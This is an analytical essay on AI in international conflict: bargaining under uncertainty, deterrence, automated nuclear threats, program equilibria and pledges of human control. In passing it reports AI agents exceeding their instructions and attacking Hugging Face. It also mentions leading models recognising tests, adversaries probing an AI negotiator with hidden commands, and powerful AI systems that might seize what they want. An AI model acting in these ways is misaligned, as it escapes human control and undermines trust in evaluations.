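In the earlier example, A put its chance of winning at 0.8 and B put it at 0.5. A wanted more than 0.7 of the prize, and B would concede no more than 0.65. Better analysis could make a deal possible even if it didn't give B the exact odds. If it raises B's estimate of A's chance to 0.6, B will concede up to 0.75, and both would accept any share for A between 0.7 and 0.75. In general, a deal is possible as long as A's estimate exceeds B's by less than the combined costs of war, here 0.25. Even two governments that relied on the same mistaken model could settle, because both would make the same mistake.

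Resolve is harder to measure. Suppose both sides agree that A would win with probability 0.6, and A believes that war would cost B 0.15. B should then concede up to 0.75, so A demands 0.7. But if B's leaders care so much about the territory that they count the cost of war as only 0.05, they will concede no more than 0.65, and the demand leads to war. Satellite images don't show how much leaders are willing to lose. A language model could look for clues in their speeches, but leaders who expected this would try to sound more determined.

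States can also fake evidence of their strength. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette (2026) advises the American military to look for ways to use AI in deception. A government that suspects deception may discount genuine evidence too, in which case that evidence does not narrow the disagreement between the two sides.

A rival's data may not include the newest weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that weapons developed with advanced AI might fall under Special Access Programs, the American rules for protecting the most sensitive military technology. For some of these programmes, the Secretary of Defense can limit information to the leaders and senior staff of a few congressional committees.

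### Can AI steady deterrence?

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that algorithms that reduce uncertainty should make deterrence more stable, because deterrence works better when each side knows more about the other's forces and resolve. CSIS adds that wars are rare, so a system trained on past crises would probably not mistake a routine move, such as extra surveillance flights, for the start of one. But the same bias towards expecting peace would also make the system slow to recognise a real attack.

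In early 2023 CSIS tested part of this argument in two games with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players advised Green, a nuclear power whose ally had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. Purple followed a script in which it escalated every round. The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups. One group's intelligence briefing described Purple's AI capabilities, and the other's left them unknown.

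At first, players who knew about Purple's AI and players who did not chose similar mixes of diplomatic, economic and military measures. The two groups also gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation throughout. In the last round, Purple attacked Green's satellites, radars and airfields, and the groups' responses differed significantly. Players who knew about the AI favoured limited strikes, while the others favoured a stronger conventional response. Some players also worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms with outdated information and make their advice worse.

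CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. The experiment cannot support such a broad conclusion, because every group faced a rival with AI, and the games varied only what players knew about that AI. The similar choices in the early rounds are also weak evidence. With about 15 players in each group, even a rise from 30 to 60 per cent in the share choosing a forceful option would probably not be statistically significant. Players also discussed the crisis with others in their group, so the games did not produce 29 independent decisions. CSIS asks for more players, more of them from outside the United States, and for groups that face different levels of AI.

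The one clear difference between the groups supports the narrower claim that ignorance of a rival's AI can make people use more force once fighting has begun. AI may therefore help states measure each other's armies while adding a capability, the AI itself, that they cannot measure.

### Knowing what the prize is worth

AI analysis might also help a government work out what it has at stake, for example by estimating what a disputed strait would be worth after subtracting the cost of holding it. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, study the effect of such knowledge in a model without AI. Two sides escalate until one concedes or a disaster, such as nuclear war, strikes both. Each side gets 1 if it concedes, 1 plus its own benefit from the prize if it prevails, and 0 if disaster strikes.

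Suppose each side knows only that its benefit if the other concedes lies between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely, so it expects 5. In equilibrium, each side must be indifferent between conceding now and holding out slightly longer. Holding out risks losing 1 in a disaster and gains 5 if the other side concedes, so each side concedes at one-fifth of the rate at which disaster strikes. Together they concede at two-fifths of that rate, so the chance that one of them concedes before disaster strikes is 0.4/1.4, or about 29 per cent. If both sides privately learn their true benefits, the chance rises to 53 per cent, because a side that learns its benefit is small concedes early, and one concession ends the confrontation.

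In this model, the gain occurs without either side learning anything about the other, but it depends on the two sides having similar information. When both start with equal knowledge, a small improvement for one side alone helps about half as much as improving both. When one side knows its stakes exactly and the other barely knows its own, however, a better estimate for the ignorant side can make disaster more likely. In Sorokin and Winter's example, the ignorant side concedes almost at once, and better information makes it hold out for longer. A state that used AI to catch up with a better-informed rival could raise the risk of disaster in the same way.

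Higher stakes also make disaster more likely. If both sides value the prize at 10 instead of 5, the chance that one concedes in time falls from 29 to 17 per cent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose status is disputed. Competition over AI could therefore make an existing dispute harder to end, regardless of how AI affects the quality of analysis.

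### When good advice hurts its user

Even perfectly accurate advice can leave a state worse off if its rival knows about the adviser. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a small game between a defender and an attacker. Two situations, A and B, are equally likely. The defender can guess which is true or decline to guess, while the attacker chooses L or R at the same time. Each cell lists the defender's payoff first, then the attacker's.

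| Attacker's choice | Defender guesses right | Defender declines | Defender guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | −10, 0 |
| R | 4, 0 | 3, 1 | −10, 0 |

Suppose the attacker has hidden its missiles at one of two sites. The defender can guess by striking one site, and the attacker can either disperse the missiles on high alert (L) or leave them at ordinary readiness (R). Without advice, a strike has an even chance of hitting the wrong site, so the defender's expected payoff from striking is −4 against L and −3 against R. The defender does better by not guessing. The attacker's best response is then R, and the defender gets 3.

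Now an AI adviser privately tells the defender which site holds the missiles. A correct guess beats declining by 1 whatever the attacker does, so the defender always guesses correctly. The attacker foresees this and switches to L, which gives it 1 rather than the 0 it would get by not switching. The defender now gets 2, and the attacker gets 1, as it did without the adviser, so the advice helps neither player. In the missile story, the advice turns a quiet standoff into a strike on missiles that are already on alert.

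The defender would gain by promising to ignore the adviser, but the attacker has no reason to believe this. If the attacker believed it and chose R, the defender could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by listening after all. The defender would gain even more from an adviser that the attacker did not know about, because the attacker would choose R and the defender would guess correctly and get 4. A false rumour of an adviser would be the worst case, since the attacker would choose L and the defender, with no advice, would decline to guess and get 1. In this game, states therefore have a strong reason to hide their analytical AI, and CSIS's players used more force when they did not know what AI their rival had.

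Military analysts worried about similar reactions before language models became widespread. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes how North Korea might build more missile launchers, or Russia might look for weapons that are harder to detect, if AI helped the United States find their existing ones. It quotes a report's warning that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing".

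Public advice can also do harm. In another game by Mattsson and colleagues, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker does not know which.

| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| Minor attack | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| No attack | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without further information, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from none. It launches a minor attack, and the defender gets 2. Suppose an AI system can publish proof of the defender's strength, and does so whenever this helps the defender. A strong defender's proof prevents any attack. But if no proof appears, the attacker can infer that the defender is weak, so it launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 half the time and −10 the other half, an average of −3.5.

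Mattsson and colleagues show that better information can hurt the state it is meant to help, which looks like a serious problem for using AI to make states more transparent. However, their game leaves out bargaining. In Fearon's model, a state that everyone knows to be weak can offer territory, and the attacker accepts because it avoids the losses of a war. Mattsson and colleagues don't claim that most crises resemble their games.

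### How a fast shift in power causes war

Suppose A and B are bargaining over a prize that yields 1 a year forever, and both states value each year's income at 0.9 times that of the year before. Owning the prize forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. A single war would settle ownership permanently and cost B 0.15. Until a war occurs, A makes all the offers.

B would win a war now with probability 0.4, so war is worth (0.4 × 10) − 0.15 = 3.85 to B. Suppose AI will cut that probability to 0.1 next year and keep it there. War will then be worth only 0.85 to B, and A will offer B no more than that. This year, A can hand over at most the year's income from the prize, which is 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + (0.9 × 0.85) = 1.77 to B, which is less than 3.85, so B attacks now.

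The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. In one year, A can compensate B for a fall in its chance of winning from 0.4 to about 0.33 at most. If B's chance fell from 0.4 to 0.1 in five equal yearly steps, A could keep the peace by giving B about 93 per cent of the income in the first year, falling gradually to about 69 per cent in the fifth. An advance in AI that took decades to change the military balance would be much less dangerous than one that took a year.

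B may not be sure that the shift is coming. If B gives it a probability of *q*, and expects its chance of winning to stay at 0.4 otherwise, then waiting is worth up to

1 + 0.9 × (0.85*q* + 3.85(1 − *q*)) = 4.465 − 2.7*q*.

When *q* is above about 23 per cent, this is less than the 3.85 that B expects from war. B can therefore attack because of a shift that it considers unlikely and that may never happen.

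Accurate forecasts of AI progress could make this risk larger or smaller. If B thinks the shift has a 15 per cent chance of happening, it waits. With a perfect forecast, it would attack in the 15 per cent of cases where the shift was coming. But if B put the chance at 50 per cent, then without a forecast it would attack at once, and a perfect forecast would halve the risk of war.

### Would a state start a war over AI?

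Some writers expect AI to cause a shift large enough for this logic to apply. Patell and Guest discuss a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let a state get its way in every area indefinitely. They doubt that advanced AI would provide one, because the leading state would also have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack to a level it could accept. But they think a rival's leaders might fear such an advantage even if it were technically impossible.

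Patell and Guest place Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), among those who think this fear is most likely to cause a preventive war. One remedy that Patell and Guest associate with the paper is deliberately preserving an international balance of AI capabilities. In a separate article, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them.

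Zachary Burdette and three colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, are at the low end of opinion on how likely AI is to cause a major war. RAND's summary of their paper, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), lists shifts in the balance of power as one of the six ways.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also suggests that preventive war is unlikely, although states have fought such wars before when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. It predicts that policymakers without concrete evidence or experience of superintelligence will dismiss it as science fiction. This disbelief guards against war, but it weakens as AI systems improve and could disappear just when a shift in power was closest, leaving the least time to negotiate.

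The costs of war are a stronger reason for doubt. In the invented example, war cost B only 0.15, or 1.5 per cent of the value of the prize. If it cost B 3 or more, B would not attack even if it was sure the shift was coming. A war against a nuclear power could easily cost that much. But Patell and Guest warn that leaders might accept the risk of nuclear war if they thought they would otherwise lose their country. An attack would also have to stop the shift, and destroying a few data centres might only delay it.

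A rival would also have to believe several things at once. Patell and Guest note that it might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that Washington would use it to destroy other states. Suppose the rival gives each of these a 60 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it. The chance of all three is then about 22 per cent, just below the threshold for war in the example. At 65 per cent each, it rises to 27 per cent, and the rival attacks. Burdette and his colleagues have the better case while leaders seriously doubt every step, but their case could weaken quickly if those doubts faded together.

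### Can a stronger state show restraint?

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it had the power to do so. Their main answer is costly signals. A costly signal is usually an action that reveals intentions because a state with other intentions would find it too expensive. Patell and Guest also include costs that would give an aggressive state a reason to behave. They distinguish four kinds:

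| Kind of signal | When the state pays | Possible example | Effect on a state that plans to attack later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public promise that puts its reputation at stake | Deters it if the penalty exceeds the gain |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI systems follow rules | None |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same research | None |
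| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets left with a third party | Deters it if the loss exceeds the gain |

Sunk and instalment costs fail to signal restraint because an aggressive state gains more than a restrained one from avoiding a war now. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 2, and an aggressive government would gain 5 by using its advantage later. A restrained government would pay up to 2 to prevent the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 7, because peace also lets it gain the 5. The aggressive government would make any payment that the restrained one would, so the rival learns nothing from such a payment.

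Costly reassurance can work better when power is not shifting. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models two groups whose members meet repeatedly and sometimes mistake a peaceful act for a hostile one. Suppose mutual peace is worth 1 to a group, attacking a peaceful opponent 0.5, being peaceful under attack −1, and mutual conflict 0. A group that wants peace will stay peaceful only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do so too. After a false alarm, a costly private message can restore that confidence, even though hostile groups sometimes send it too. Such messages make conflicts less likely to start, but if they can leak, a public record of failed attempts at peace can make conflicts last longer.

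The two signals that could restrain an aggressive government have to be very large because of what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A penalty that looks severe today may mean little to a state once it has become much richer and stronger. In the example, a loss of reputation worth 3 would not prevent an attack worth 5. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit, and foreign governments might no longer be able to retaliate.

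A reducible cost would not depend on anyone's disapproval. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This avoids the question of when to return the assets, since the United States could use them throughout. An aggressive United States might take the chips back by force, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time. Patell and Guest consider such arrangements speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to agree to them today.

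They also consider removing the option of attack altogether, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with an attack or weapons that work only in response to aggression. A rival would need proof that the known systems had these limits and that no secret system lacked them. Even a system with the right limits might help design a successor without them. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, so no government could offer this guarantee soon.

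The type-shift problem is that a government's intentions can change. A president who sincerely wants restraint may lose an election, or may want more as more becomes possible. Suppose the rival would lose 2 from a preventive war and 10 from an American attack with a decisive advantage. The rival refrains from war only if it thinks the chance of such an attack is at most 2/10, or 20 per cent. If a restrained government has a 5 per cent chance of turning aggressive each year, the chance that it has done so is about 19 per cent after four years and 23 per cent after five. A promise of restraint could then keep the peace for four years, which might be enough if the rival expected to catch up by then.

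Patell and Guest apply this condition to tying hands, but in their model a penalty larger than the gain would also stop a government that had turned aggressive. Changes of intention are therefore most dangerous when the penalty is too small to deter. Several of their more practical proposals, such as giving Congress more control over decisions to use force, would make it harder for a new president to abandon the policy unilaterally.

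Such measures may reassure a rival that is unsure of either American superiority or American hostility, but not one that is certain of both. In the shifting-power example, B attacks if it puts the chance of the shift at 30 per cent but waits if it puts it at 20 per cent, so reassurance has to remove only part of its fear. The measures could also increase that fear, because new rules for AI-derived weapons suggest that such weapons are coming. Patell and Guest acknowledge this risk, but think the benefits of reassurance probably outweigh it.

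## Can threats and promises made through AI be believed?

A state can sometimes make a threat more believable by giving up control over whether to carry it out. Thomas Schelling made this argument about nuclear crises in the 1960s, and the game of Chicken illustrates it. Suppose A hands its decision to a machine that will stand firm whatever happens, and B knows this. B now gets a payoff of 2 if it yields and 1 if it stands firm, so it yields and A gets 4. Schelling compared the move to throwing the steering wheel out of a car while another car approaches head-on, which works only if the other driver sees it. If both sides hand over control to such machines before either learns what the other has done, both stand firm and get 1 each.

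Promises have a similar weakness, because a state may later prefer to break them. A machine that nobody could reprogram might therefore make promises more believable too.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite retaliation. Schelling thought a state could still exert pressure by raising the risk of a disaster that neither side wants. He imagined two climbers roped together. Neither would believe a threat to jump, but if one moves closer to the edge, an accident becomes more likely and the other may give in.

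Schwartz and Horowitz argue in *Delegating Destruction* (2026) that automation should make nuclear threats more credible, since a computer does not factor in the harm retaliation would bring unless someone programs it to. The Soviet Union came close to automating nuclear launch during the Cold War. Its Dead Hand system, built to guarantee retaliation after a first strike, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, then checked whether it still had a link to the leadership. If it did not, it passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker, so a person would still give the order.

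Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation would also help an aggressor. Participants in three surveys read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin kept control of the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the missiles or aircraft. In the first survey, of 800 British adults, the AI version stated that a computer would make the final decision. The other two surveys omitted this because a real system might include an override. The Members of Parliament (MPs) in the third survey read both versions, while the other participants read only one. The table shows what automation added to the threat.

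| Survey | Belief that Russia would launch if NATO crossed the line | Willingness to cross the line | Belief that Russia might launch by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 adults, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% | About 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 adults, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference | Lower: support fell by about 9 points | No significant difference |

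Stating the nuclear threat explicitly added more to its credibility among MPs than automating it. In the preprint of *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 34.3 per cent after a vague warning, 38.5 per cent after an explicit threat and 39.1 per cent after an automated one. Fewer MPs were willing to defy the automated threat, but the nine-point difference is a net shift of only about ten MPs. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs felt less sure of their estimate when nobody could reason with the decision-maker, or that they would find it easier to justify backing down from a machine.

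Automation did not make the public in the first survey see Russia as significantly more threatening, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat already alarmed them. It did make them more afraid of an accident, and Schwartz and Horowitz think this fear could help the state that makes the threat. That follows only if the state would switch the automated system off once its opponent backed down, because the survey asked about mistaken launches that could happen even if NATO respected the red line.

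The surveys also told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, accept that a real state would find this hard to prove. It would not share the software in case an enemy found a flaw, and leaders are reluctant to give up control over such decisions. If automation brings an advantage, a state can also gain by pretending to have it. They argue that a target may still back down if it only suspects the system is real. But if the target thought there was an even chance of a bluff, an effect of 12 points would presumably shrink to about 6.

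A language model would be a poor choice for carrying out an automatic threat, because the threat depends on the machine doing the same thing every time, and models often change their answers between runs. A simple sensor wired to a switch would be easier to predict, but it would also launch on a false alarm that someone like Petrov might have questioned.

### What the threat costs its owner

Suppose a state faces a 5 per cent chance each year of an attack that would do 20 units of damage, so its expected loss is 1 unit a year. An automated launch device would deter the attack completely, but a false launch would do 100 units of damage. The device is worth having only if the chance of a false launch is below 1 per cent a year. Nobody could establish that by watching the device work, since it would take about 300 years without a false launch to be 95 per cent confident that the chance was that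 low.

The device is worth less if deterrence sometimes fails. Suppose it cuts the chance of an attack from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, but any attack now triggers a launch that raises the total cost to 100. The expected loss is then 1 a year, the same as without the device, so its owner gains nothing even if it never launches by mistake. Without the device, leaders could still decide not to escalate after an attack.

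Each state's device also endangers its rival. Suppose two states face the same threat, and each can build a device that deters attacks completely but has a 0.6 per cent yearly chance of a false launch. A false launch by either side causes each state a loss of 100. A state that builds the device avoids an expected yearly loss of 1 from attack and adds one of 0.6 from false launches, so it gains 0.4 whatever the other does. If both build one, each also loses 0.6 from the other's device and is 0.2 worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the states could escape it only if each believed the other's promise not to build.

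### Programs that can read each other

In theory, software can make a credible promise. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma over missile limits, suppose mutual cooperation gives each state 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5. Each state writes a program to play for it, and each program can read the other's text before moving. If both states submit a program that cooperates when the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise, both programs cooperate and each state gets 3. If one state submitted anything else, the other's program would defect, leaving the first state with at most 1. Neither state can gain by switching programs alone, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game has only one round. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such games in 2004 and called this a program equilibrium.

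Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so cooperation is possible but not certain. The matching rule is also fragile, since one extra space in one program makes both defect. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust rule in 2019. With a small probability, the program cooperates without checking the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program and copies its move. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. If the program cooperates this way 5 per cent of the time, an opponent that always defects averages 1.2, below the 3 it would get by cooperating.

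An AI negotiator built on a language model fits this scheme badly. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers it acquired in training, and a government would want to keep those secret because sharing them would give away whatever advantage the model provides as an analyst. Mattsson and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players each search one of two places for a treasure and split it if both find it. A player whose adviser reveals the right place gets three-quarters of the treasure on average, but only half if the rival receives the same advice.

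A state that agreed to share its AI's code could still cheat. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, note that it might hand over fake code, or change the real code after sharing it. Inspectors would therefore also need to confirm that the code they examined was the version running during the talks.

Reading the weights would not reveal how the model will act either, because researchers cannot yet reliably predict a large model's behaviour from its weights alone. The matching rule does not require anyone to understand the weights, only to check that two files are identical. But a model's behaviour also depends on its prompt, so a state could still instruct its own copy to cheat if the rule covers only the weights. Extending the rule to prompts would require both states to give their negotiators the same instructions, which would defeat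 the purpose of having two negotiators.

A rival that holds a copy of the AI system can also search it for weaknesses. It could privately test thousands of hidden commands like those in the MIT negotiation contest, then send only the one that worked best.

### Testing a copy before making a deal

A state that cannot learn much by reading a model could still run it and see what it does. Kovařík and colleagues analyse games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If she trusts the AI and it cooperates, she and Bobble split a profit of $50,000. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. Alice walks away if she cannot check what the AI will do, because she expects that trusting it would lose her the money.

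Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run the AI in isolation and learn what it will do. In the cooperative equilibrium, the AI defects 7 per cent of the time and Alice runs the test five times in six. These figures make each side indifferent between its options. Skipping the test saves Alice $7,000 but carries a 7 per cent risk of losing $100,000, which also averages $7,000. Cooperating earns Bobble $25,000 for certain. Defecting earns it $150,000 only if Alice skips the test, which she does one time in six, so it also averages $25,000. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

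If the test cost only $1,000, the AI would defect 1 per cent of the time, but Alice would still run the test five times in six. A test priced above $20,000 would cost more than the deal was worth to her. The original equilibrium also remains possible, so Alice may still reject the deal without testing because she expects the AI to defect.

Kovařík and colleagues prove more generally that if lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, an easy enough test creates an equilibrium that is better for both players. A crisis usually involves other obstacles, such as the need to keep secrets. In another of their examples, two partners can start a business whose profits one of them would protect with a password. If the other can easily simulate the choice of password, the first will refuse to start the business. A government that shared the system that plans its submarine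 patrols would run the same risk, because the other side could predict the patrols.

In Chicken, a perfect forecast can hurt the side that has it. If A always simulates B's system before moving, B can instruct that system to stand firm, knowing that A will see this and yield. B gains the same advantage as a driver who throws away the steering wheel, so A gets 2 and B gets 4.

These results assume that the test predicts the system's exact move, including any random choice. A language model samples its words, so a test can show only how often it defects. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) drops the assumption and still finds that simulation can increase trust and cooperation. For a language model, 300 runs without a defection would give an inspector 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below 1 per cent, but only in the situations tested.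 The result would also apply to real talks only if the model could not tell them from a test, but leading models can often recognise a test.

### Who would answer for a broken deal?

When a state negotiates through an AI system, the other side could try to hold the system's operator responsible for the promises the system makes. If breaking a deal would gain the operator 5, and the other side has a 40 per cent chance of proving who was responsible, the penalty must exceed 12.5 to deter a breach. A court could impose that on a company, but hardly on a major power. AI also gives governments a new excuse, that the system exceeded its instructions. Sometimes this will be true, as it apparently was when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and each genuine case makes false excuses easier to believe.

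Reputation discourages broken promises only if whoever breaks them is still there to suffer for it. In the missile example, cooperation needs at least an even chance of another round. If a developer is 60 per cent likely to replace a model before the next deal, the model has only a 40 per cent chance of another round, so a model that cared only about its own future should defect. A government outlasts any version and can tell each one to protect the government's reputation. Its rivals would still learn less from the models' record than from a diplomat's, because a developer's next model can behave very differently from its last.

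A more radical proposal is to give AI systems something of their own to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein describe humans and future AI systems with different goals as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking. They propose giving such systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue. Both sides could then profit from a long series of trades, which an attack would end.

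This idea is harder to apply between states than within one country's legal system. An AI party would need to believe that a court would enforce its contract against a government that could switch it off. It would also need stable preferences about what it owned, which language models have shown only under favourable conditions. If a thousand copies of the system were running, it would be unclear which of them owed a debt. A rival could also bribe a negotiator that owned property. The commitment problem would return if AI systems became much more powerful than the governments they dealt with, because they might then gain more by taking what they wanted than by trading for it.

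### Pledges to keep humans in control

Governments have already made promises about AI and nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea has promised, in varying terms, to leave the choice to use these weapons to people. That makes seven of the nine. The Arms Control Association collects these statements in *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which it last reviewed in July 2026.

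| State | What it has said |
|---|---|
| United States | It will keep a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use (2026) |
| Britain | It will maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times (2022) |
| France | It will maintain human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use (2022) |
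| China | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, jointly with the United States) |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a "decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons (2026) |
| India | Decisions about nuclear weapons will remain under human control (2026) |
| Pakistan | It endorsed a text from a 2024 summit in Seoul with almost the same wording as France's pledge |

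Russia's statement is so recent that Schwartz and Horowitz still listed Russia in January 2026 as having made no such pledge. The Seoul text is not legally binding, and China did not sign it (Fortune, 2024).

China and India promise human control over the decision, which allows AI to prepare the information behind it. The American and French wording also covers the steps that inform the decision, but a person can take part in every step and still pass on a machine's mistake, as the case of the Chinese cargo ship showed. Dead Hand would arguably have satisfied several of these pledges, because an official in the bunker gave the final order. A president with a few minutes to act on a false warning would arguably satisfy them too. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that nuclear-armed states may adopt launch on warning, a policy of firing before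 incoming missiles land. That policy would keep a human in charge but leave very little time for judgement.

The nuclear-armed states have not agreed on what human control means. Russia has opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. A state that wants its rivals to fear an automated launch also has a reason to keep its pledge of human control vague.

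Outsiders would struggle to check even a precise pledge. Schwartz and Horowitz favour a treaty against automated launch but think compliance would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to verify. Rivals cannot inspect secret launch software, so a state cannot prove to them either that it has kept humans in control or that it has automated its launch. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a formal commitment would still make getting caught more damaging, especially if states also wrote it into domestic law.

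The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes that nuclear-armed states also hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks". The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* supports repeated reviews of whether people can still interrupt automated processes and whether anyone could corrupt the data. Such reviews would help a government keep its promise, but they would reassure a rival only if the rival could see the results. It would be easier to show an inspector a physical safeguard, such as a launch switch that only a person can close, than to show that there is no hidden program. The Arms Control Association reports no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to enforce the principle.

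## How should an analyst model an AI-assisted decision?

A state that cannot verify how a rival will use its AI systems still has to guess how the rival will respond to a threat. An analyst can treat the rival as an exact utility maximiser, allow for mistakes or shallow reasoning, or run a similar language model many times and count how often it gives each answer. These approaches can lead to opposite advice about the same threat.

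### One threat, five predictions

Suppose state A is considering a threat against state B, which has delegated its response to a language model. B's utilities are −3 for conceding, −2 for standing firm and −6 for escalating. A's payoffs from those responses are 4, −1 and −20, and A gets 0 if it makes no threat. The last column of the table shows what the threat is worth to A under each approach.

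| Approach | What it assumes about B | What the analyst needs | Where it fails | Value of the threat to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact maximiser | Always picks its best option | B's ranking of the options | Mistakes and close calls | −1 |
| Quantal response | Picks better options more often, by the logit choice rule | B's utilities and λ | Errors unrelated to utility, such as position bias | +0.08 if λ = 1; −1.99 if λ = 0.3 |
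| Level-k reasoning | Thinks a fixed number of steps ahead | The number of steps, and what a player who takes none would do | Depth that changes from game to game | −1 at level 1; possibly 4 at level 2 |
| Measured choice distribution | Will answer as it did in tests | Many runs under realistic conditions | New situations and rare answers | +0.16 if 100 runs give 27 concessions, 72 refusals and 1 escalation |
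| Mixture | Usually follows one pattern but occasionally switches to another | Evidence of how often it switches | A switch that no test triggers | −0.12 if λ = 1 and B has a 1% chance of switching to certain escalation |

If B is an exact maximiser, it stands firm, because −2 is the highest utility it can get. A would then lose 1 by making the threat, so A stays silent. Under the other four approaches, B might not stand firm.

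### When B makes mistakes

Under the logit choice rule with λ = 1, B concedes with probability 0.265, stands firm with probability 0.721 and escalates with probability 0.013. The threat is then worth (0.265 × 4) − 0.721 − (0.013 × 20), or about +0.08, to A. With λ = 0.3, which makes B's choice noisier, the probabilities are 0.363, 0.490 and 0.147, and the threat is worth −1.99. A little noise helps A because B sometimes concedes by mistake, but more noise hurts A because B escalates by mistake more often. The threat is worth making only if λ lies between about 0.8 and 1.3.

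Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, extends this rule to several players. Each player follows the logit choice rule and correctly anticipates how often the others make mistakes. In the threat example, B responds to A's move, so the rule for B is enough. If both sides moved at once, each side's mistakes would change what the other should do, and the equilibrium would be the set of choice probabilities at which both sides' expectations are correct.

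This equilibrium describes people much better than it describes language models. In *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) fitted it to 201,600 decisions by six OpenAI models of the GPT-5 series, in twelve games that economists had already tested on people. The average error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (0 when predicted and observed frequencies match exactly), was 0.009 for pairs of people and 0.243 for pairs of AI players. The predicted probability of an observed outcome was typically 99 per cent of its observed frequency for people, but only 78 per cent for the AI players.

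Zhao and colleagues propose a more flexible equilibrium, in which the players' choices can be correlated and each action has its own tolerance for mistakes. For pairs of AI players, it reduced the average error by only 3 per cent. That is a small gain for an approach with four adjustable numbers per game, since three numbers are enough to describe the frequencies of all four outcomes. The researchers also tested each equilibrium on the data they had fitted it to, so the results don't show how well either would predict a new game.

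*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* provides a harder test by fitting each approach to some plays of a bluffing game and scoring it on others. Each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims to hold that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns points, but a player loses points if the opponent challenges a bluff. Under one very simple approach, a language model with a low number bluffs at a fixed rate, whatever the payoffs. This approach predicted the new plays at least as well as the logit rule or the equilibrium for every language model with reliable data.

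For GPT-4o-mini, the fixed rate typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 70 per cent, while the logit rule did no better than a coin toss. The logit rule may have failed partly because the paper's utility estimates used an earlier, simplified version of the payoffs. But for Claude Haiku 4.5, even the fixed rate gave the actual choice a probability of only about 54 per cent.

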